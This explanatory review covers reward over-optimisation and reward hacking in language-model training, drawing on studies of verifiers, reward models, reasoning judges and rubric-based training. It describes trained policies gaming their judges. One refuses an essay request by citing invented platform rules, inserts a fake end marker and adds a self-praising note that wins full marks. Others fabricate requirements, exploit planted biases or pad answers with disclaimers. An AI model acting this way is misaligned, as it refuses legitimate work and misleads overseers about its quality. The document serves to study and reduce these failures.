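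A policy that starts with 10% good answers and 1% faulty ones can still end up giving only a faulty one, although it seems safe by that rule. With many possible answers, the most common individual answer wins, even if it doesn't belong to the most common kind, because each accepted answer's parameter grows in proportion to that answer's own probability. Suppose the good 10% consists of 1,000 different wordings with a probability of 0.01% each, the faulty 1% is one stock reply, and the remaining 89% consists of 8,900 rejected wordings, also at 0.01% each. When acceptance has risen from 11% to 55%, the faulty reply accounts for 50% of all answers, and good answers have dropped from 10% to 5%. With further training, the policy gives only the faulty reply. A KL penalty would have held that reply to 9% at the optimum.

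Real language models share parameters between answers, so making one answer more probable changes others too. For this case, Moya and colleagues derive a general condition. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and e the share of accepted answers that are errors. Let C, E and R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, which are the directions in which to adjust the parameters to make each group more common. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers then changes at the rate

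p(1 − p) · [(E − C)·(C − R) + e·‖E − C‖²]

The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of errors, so errors can reinforce themselves. When the sum is positive, errors make up a growing share of accepted answers. The number of correct answers can still rise for a while if acceptance rises quickly enough.

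They checked this in simulations with eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected answers. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of the policy's answers. The first term started at −1 and the second at 4e, so the share of errors among accepted answers would initially grow if it exceeded 25%. When that share started at 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

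They then kept the 30% starting point and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which altered the first term. Correctness soon began to fall with a value of +1, but rose for the whole run with −3. The outcome therefore can't be predicted from the contents of the top tier alone.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After training without correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result confirms that training can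 settle almost entirely on accepted errors. Because the researchers planted the shortcut and included accepted errors in the fine-tuning data, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

The same paper proves that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee to detect accepted errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. If the labels "correct" and "error" were swapped among the accepted answers, the verifier's verdicts would stay the same, so training would produce the same record and the same policy. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The paper's general bound allows the probability of accepted errors to change by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. At the 2.2 nats of the example with 10% good and 1% faulty answers, the bound allows any change. The 9% figure is tighter because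 it describes the exact optimum for one score.

This does not rule out methods that use other knowledge of the task, such as a reader's understanding of the answers. Moya and colleagues add audits, which reveal whether some accepted answers are correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the errors found, but only in directions that don't slow the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised correctness on test prompts to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The theory assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and its guarantee for the correction requires audits to cover every error the policy might produce.

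### Scores that separate equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, consider the opposite fault, in which a score separates answers that deserve a tie. Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Their list of players includes six correct answers, among them Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, an open reward model, scores Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scores Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

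They define two measures, both of which treat scores within a tolerance ε of each other as tied. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. In the Wimbledon example with ε = 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%. It fails two comparisons between right and wrong answers, both involving Farah.

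Conventional tests of reward models mostly measure discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues show that a model can be perfect by that measure and still have no specificity. In their main theoretical model, true quality takes whole-number values, and the reward is

r = s · quality + d + noise

where s and d are constants and the noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The noise is too small to lift a worse answer above a better one, so discriminative ability is perfect at ε = 0. But two equally good answers almost never have exactly the same score, so specificity is zero.

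Raising the tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability. With ε measured in units of s, and for answers one level of quality apart,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4. It reaches its maximum of 5/6 at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. If answers are simply good or bad, a single threshold halfway between the two groups achieves 100% on both measures.

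This proof relies mainly on the noise being bounded, which keeps the scores of good and bad answers from overlapping and so guarantees that a perfect threshold exists. In an appendix, the researchers use normally distributed noise instead, which makes the scores overlap. Discretising still gives a higher average of the two measures at every tolerance below 1. But at the tolerance that suits the raw score best, the improvement shrinks towards zero as the noise gets smaller, and with more noise, discretising can considerably reduce discriminative ability. For example, if the gap between good and bad answers is twice the standard deviation of the noise, their formulas give a discriminative ability of 92% for the raw score at ε = 0 and 71% for the best threshold. The average of the two measures is 0.72 with the threshold and 0.68 for the raw score at its best tolerance. Anyone who cares more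 about telling good answers from bad than about treating equal answers equally could reasonably keep the raw score.

The proofs also assume that reward rises linearly with quality, that the noise has the same spread at every level, and that there are only two levels. Viswanathan and colleagues expect the results to extend to more levels but haven't shown it.

A perfect threshold is also useful only if someone can find it. The paper's practical method runs the reward model several times with small, random parts of its network switched off, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close together and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, four raw reward models had discriminative abilities of 93% to 99% but specificities of only 35% to 45%. Grouping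 raised specificity for all four. For the model GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. Splitting the answers at the median score reduced discriminative ability to about two-thirds for every model, so the position of the threshold matters a great deal.

The theory doesn't explain why low specificity should make a trained policy worse. With the bounded noise of the main model, the highest-scoring answer is always one of the best, so maximising the raw reward produces good answers. At the KL-penalised optimum, the noise only adds to the KL divergence, as other independent light-tailed errors do. When β is a tenth of s, the noise adds 1.3 nats.

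Actual harm must therefore come from something the proofs don't cover. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the noise is often easier to learn than quality. For instance, a reward model might slightly prefer hedged language, and a policy can learn to write "possibly" much sooner than it learns to solve harder problems. If the policy then hedges far more than any text in the reward model's training data, the bound on the noise may no longer hold.

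### Whether to make finer or coarser distinctions at the top

Zhang and colleagues want reward models to distinguish excellent answers from great ones, while Viswanathan and colleagues want many of these distinctions removed. Each group reports that its approach trains better models. Their mathematical results don't conflict, because the two groups make different assumptions about quality. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theorem that no two answers are equally good, so a tie always loses information. Viswanathan and colleagues assume in their proofs that all good answers are equally good, so any distinction among them is an error.

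Most tasks probably fall between these extremes, and the better choice can differ from one prompt to the next. A request for the name of a Wimbledon winner has many equally good answers, so ranking them can only do harm. Two treatment plans that both pass a basic medical rubric may differ in ways that matter to the patient, and a reliable finer score would improve the policy. A finer score helps only if the answers differ in quality and it ranks them correctly more often than not.

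The evidence on that point is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with the preferences of a stronger model. For pairs of answers from the better of two models, their initial rubrics agreed with the stronger model 40% of the time, and their best refined rubrics 49%. For pairs from the weaker model, agreement was between 66% and 70%. These figures count every tie as a disagreement, so those below 50% do not show that the rubrics ranked pairs worse than chance. A rubric that tied 40% of pairs and ranked two-thirds of the others correctly would also score 40%. Such a rubric might well be worth refining, whereas one that ranked 60% of pairs backwards would be better if it left pairs tied.

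Discretising scores can also slow training, because algorithms that learn from differences between the scores of several answers to a prompt learn nothing when all the answers tie. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slow learning, but they argue that more variation in reward is not always better, since variation between equally good answers only trains the policy to imitate the score's quirks.

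When the top tier includes faulty answers, the number of levels matters less than what separates them. For example, the tier with 10% good and 1% faulty answers could be given an extra criterion that answers must meet to stay in it, which would make the score finer at the top. If half the good answers but only a tenth of the faulty ones meet the criterion, the faulty share at the KL-penalised optimum falls from 9% to 2%. If half the good answers and all the faulty ones meet it, the faulty share rises to 17%.

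## Experiments that track true quality as optimisation proceeds

Asking people to judge answers at several stages of optimisation is the most direct way to test whether true quality rises and then falls in real training, as the mathematics allows. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

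Weaker penalties let the policies drift further from the base model. With this reward model, a β of 0.10 led to a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 to 9.4 and 0.05 to 19, and one policy reached 250 nats. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The researchers' final policies, trained against a newer reward model, stopped at 14 and 18 nats.

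Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, a cruder proxy that automatically measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier than with their reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the base model. When the summaries came from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

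These results have the great advantage of coming from human judgements, but they give only a rough curve for a single reward model. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons alone, and precise curves for many reward models would have taken far more.

### A simulated gold score

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by taking their gold score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

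The gold score rose and then fell, and its path depended on the method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the base model. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls with further optimisation.

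The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. Solving for d gives the following results.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

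(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The score is 0.90 with 10 answers, 1.18 with 100 and 1.16 with 60,000, so a developer who overshoots the peak in this example wastes a lot of computing but loses little quality. The same coefficients in the reinforcement-learning formula would put the peak at nearly 3,000 nats, so values fitted for one method can't be used for the other.

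Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula was not tested this way, and it can't be right near the start of training because its slope there is infinite. The proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula described them well.

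Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score instead of KL. For a given proxy score, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first, but it reached a higher peak.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β can move the peak a long way. With α fixed at 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

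More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average test loss down to 0.686, and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues report that this contradicts other results from inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their set-up.

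Policy size made less difference. A 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Its gold score also peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it can't rule out a trend.

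The KL penalty did not change the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence from the base model. It made the policy settle at some distance from the base model instead of moving further away as training went on, and stronger penalties made it settle sooner. A developer could therefore have got the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even their runs without a penalty were partly restrained.

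Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's private ones. Their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether combining several reward models would reduce over-optimisation. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold reward model with 7 billion, trained on human preferences.

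### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It takes the exact solution to the penalised objective, with its factor of e^(r/β) for each answer, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(policy's probability of y / base model's probability of y) + constant

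Here β is again the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards fit the human choices.

DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it has no outside score to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation across a range of KL budgets with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. The researchers didn't have the computing power to test larger models.

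The DPO formula suggests one way this can happen. The fit depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two answers in a comparison. If the probability of the preferred answer halves while that of the rejected answer drops to a tenth, the fit improves even though both answers have become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other answers, which may include bad ones that no labeller saw. DPO is therefore still subject to errors that come from limited data, even though it has no separate reward model.

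### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a share p of these answers suits any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats,

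gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m). The limit on KL arises because picking the best of m answers requires a KL divergence of roughly log m nats. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

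Under this formula, additional data has steeply diminishing returns. If p = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), which grows by one nat each time the data increases 2.7-fold. Because p is a stylised quantity, the rule is a guide to how fast the budget should grow, not to its starting value.

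To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They fitted this peak as a + b·f(M) for several functions f. For the 0.6B proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

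The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest, because plain log M explained 99.0%. A statistical test did not distinguish the two forms for the 0.6B proxy, and plain log M fitted slightly better when the researchers added noise to that proxy's training labels. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M). Under either form, doubling an already large dataset would bring little gain.

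Aouad and colleagues kept the number of comparisons per prompt at 300 and added prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may therefore owe as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons. They also used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do. They trained no policies, but they got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the optimum of KL-penalised training.

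Their theory explains the plateau in quality better than the decline. The proxy in their proof assigns each answer its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Any policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward could never lower the gold reward. A decline requires a proxy that rates some answers higher than the data justify, as trained reward models evidently do.

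### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reward models with judges that score answers from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The researchers used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7B to 14B parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4B to 8B parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

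All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually over-optimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell sharply. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as they did with larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments. KL penalties of four strengths, tested with the 14B judge, did not prevent over-optimisation, and neither did rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

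Most reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then, by reinforcement learning, to match its scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
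| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies trained against it would over-optimise. The 14B judge with rubrics had the closest agreement of any judge in the table, but policies trained against it still over-optimised. Judging by the gold scores alone, the distilled reasoning judges seem to have prevented over-optimisation.

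Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, but the answers had not improved to match. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, the policy refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then printed a fake marker for the end of its answer, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

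The judge's instructions already called for very poor marks for answers designed to win a high score. The researchers added instructions aimed at this particular trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline system. The Llama policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, a higher rate than much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 achieved, but only 39% of the time on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. The other two policies did not do as well.

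A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one, did better still, winning 91% of comparisons in creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. Its answers included made-up requirements that they met and the rival answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge would fool the gold judge too. The judges trained without distillation had weaknesses of their own, which the gold judge could expose. The gold score can't show whether the slow improvement before the sudden rise was genuine.

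This is adversarial Goodhart, and an 8B policy arrived at it through trial and error, against a gold judge many times its size.

### What a simulated gold score cannot show

A gold model's score is itself an imperfect measure of quality, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with n = 10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected an explanation of how potholes let in water and damage cars, which scored higher, at 0.55, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer.

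Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are the most misleading. Suppose that true quality, a shared error and an error found only in the proxy are independent normal variables with equal variances. By the formula for normal errors, selection that raises the proxy score by 3 points then raises the gold score by 2 points but true quality by only 1. A study that relied on the gold score would report twice the real improvement. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people. Choosing models from different families does not rule out such correlation, since the judges in the study by Liu and colleagues came from Alibaba and the gold judge from OpenAI.

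Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, however small the difference. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, human labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training comparisons. Coste and colleagues imitated this disagreement by reversing a random quarter of the labels, which made mistakes as likely on obvious comparisons as on close ones. In the summarisation project, however, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest. Aouad and colleagues imitated human labelling more closely by making reversals more likely when two answers had similar gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Their peak scores still grew with the logarithm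 of the amount of data, though the fit was looser.

Random noise of either kind averages out as the data grows, but people also make mistakes in a consistent direction, and the reward model learns those mistakes more reliably with more data. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A simulated study can't reveal this kind of failure, because its gold score is correct by definition.

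## Re-marking of models trained on rubrics

When a policy trains on a rubric, a stronger judge can re-mark its answers against the same criteria. If the training judge decided that an answer met a criterion and the stronger judge disagrees, the training judge probably misread the answer. The stronger judge can also compare the policy's answers with the base model's without seeing the rubric. If it prefers the policy's answers only when it uses the rubric, the rubric probably leaves out something that matters.

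Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made both comparisons. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, under otherwise identical settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then re-marked the answers using the same instructions as the training judges.

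On answers from the base model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors favoured the policy. In medicine, it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

### When the judge misreads the answer

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it, and defined

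exploitation rate = (weight of incorrect new credits) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 10, 5, 5 and 5, and the whole panel rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is 10/25, or 40%.

| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
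| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the credit the policy was gaining was for criteria that no panel member thought it had met. This share also rose for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The base model's answers met only about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight, which helps explain how the starting rate could be 39% when the weak judge wrongly credits only 10% of medical criteria. Out of every 100 criteria, the judge would credit about 22 of the 29 that were met and wrongly credit 10 more, so nearly a third of its credits would be wrong before any training.

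The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when real gains stop and false ones continue at the same pace. The panel's scores show that real gains did stop. In medicine, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, they rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. A measure based on the policy's own probabilities showed that improvement had stopped, but the weak judge's scores did not, since they peaked at or near the end of both runs.

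Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain according to the paper's table of scores, or 25% according to the text. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore over-optimised the policy after step 200, but still left it well above the base model on this benchmark.

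To find out why the training judges gave false credit, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to describe the error in each of 53,447 cases, and grouped the descriptions into three types. The table gives a case of each type and an invented answer that a judge might wrongly credit for the same reason. The invented answers are marked against a criterion from the medical rubrics, which requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, diluting the blood.

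| Error | Share | Case from the study | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The judge accepted several examples when the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation | "Plasma volume rises in pregnancy." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The judge accepted a recommendation without the required reason for it | "Blood is more dilute in pregnancy." |
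| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the one required | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several ways." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The policies therefore don't seem to have discovered a single trick, unlike those trained by Liu and colleagues, though one could go unnoticed in categories this broad. They mostly produced more of the kinds of answers that judges already tended to misread.

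### When the rubric leaves things out

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel of three models compared the final policy trained with the strong judge to the base model on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't.

For the comparison without rubrics, each panel member rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the changes when the same policy answered HealthBench prompts.

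| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria for safety disclaimers,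 which a policy can learn to add to almost any answer.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the answers to a given prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such relationship (−0.01).

This last result makes the fall in factual correctness harder to interpret. The panel's instructions tied that rating to the number of errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more. An answer with three times as many claims would therefore get a lower rating even if each claim were just as likely to be true. The panel also had to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it means the verdict without the rubric also depends on what the researchers asked for.

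The panel was less critical on HealthBench prompts. Among the prompts where its majority had a preference both with and without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 57% when judging without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. But those rubrics weren't used in training, so they cannot explain why ratings given without a rubric fell less. A likelier reason is that the answers to these prompts became only 1.7 times as long.

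The policy trained with the strong judge improved by nearly half on HealthBench's rubrics, but the panel, rating without the rubrics, found its answers slightly worse overall than the base model's. A benchmark that uses a rubric can expose a lenient training judge, but it can miss problems that its own rubric also overlooks.

The overall rating fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge, the best of the four, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train policies on rubrics with different weights, so the link to the rubrics' make-up remains a correlation.

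### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is 100 when a judge and the experts agree on every criterion. It gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

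| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so the experts might have sided with the judge in many of the cases where the panel rejected its new credits (15% to 28% of them). The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, since it agreed with the experts less well than every panel member did in both subjects.

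Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because they count a credit as exploited only if all three panel members reject it. This is true only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so the three may well share some errors. The choice of judge matters most in close cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

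The experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to other prompts, so their marks don't show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has trained against a rubric. If the policies had learned to fool the panel as well, its scores would understate the problem. The experts also marked only individual criteria, so no human marks confirm the panel's overall preference for the base model.

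The trend in the exploitation rate is more reliable than its level. A panel that is always slightly too strict would raise the rate throughout training, but would not by itself make it climb from 39% to 65%. Although the researchers trained only one policy in each setting, the rate rose under the weak judge in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

### Judges with planted biases

Planting an error in the judge removes the doubt about whether it was wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an environment called CHERRL. One judge marks the answer against the rubric, and another checks only for a chosen feature. The policy trains on

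proxy score = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The rubric score alone serves as the gold score, so any gap between the two comes from the planted bias.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with one of four biases at a time, on either health or instruction-following prompts. The biases favoured particular words, friendly closing phrases, a three-part structure, or praise of the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were friendly phrases on instruction-following prompts and the three-part structure on health prompts, perhaps because the model rarely produced these features on those prompts.

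How soon the hacking began seems to have depended on whether the feature already appeared in good answers. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For example, if a feature appears in 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones, this odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53.

| Planted bias | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
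|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part structure | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
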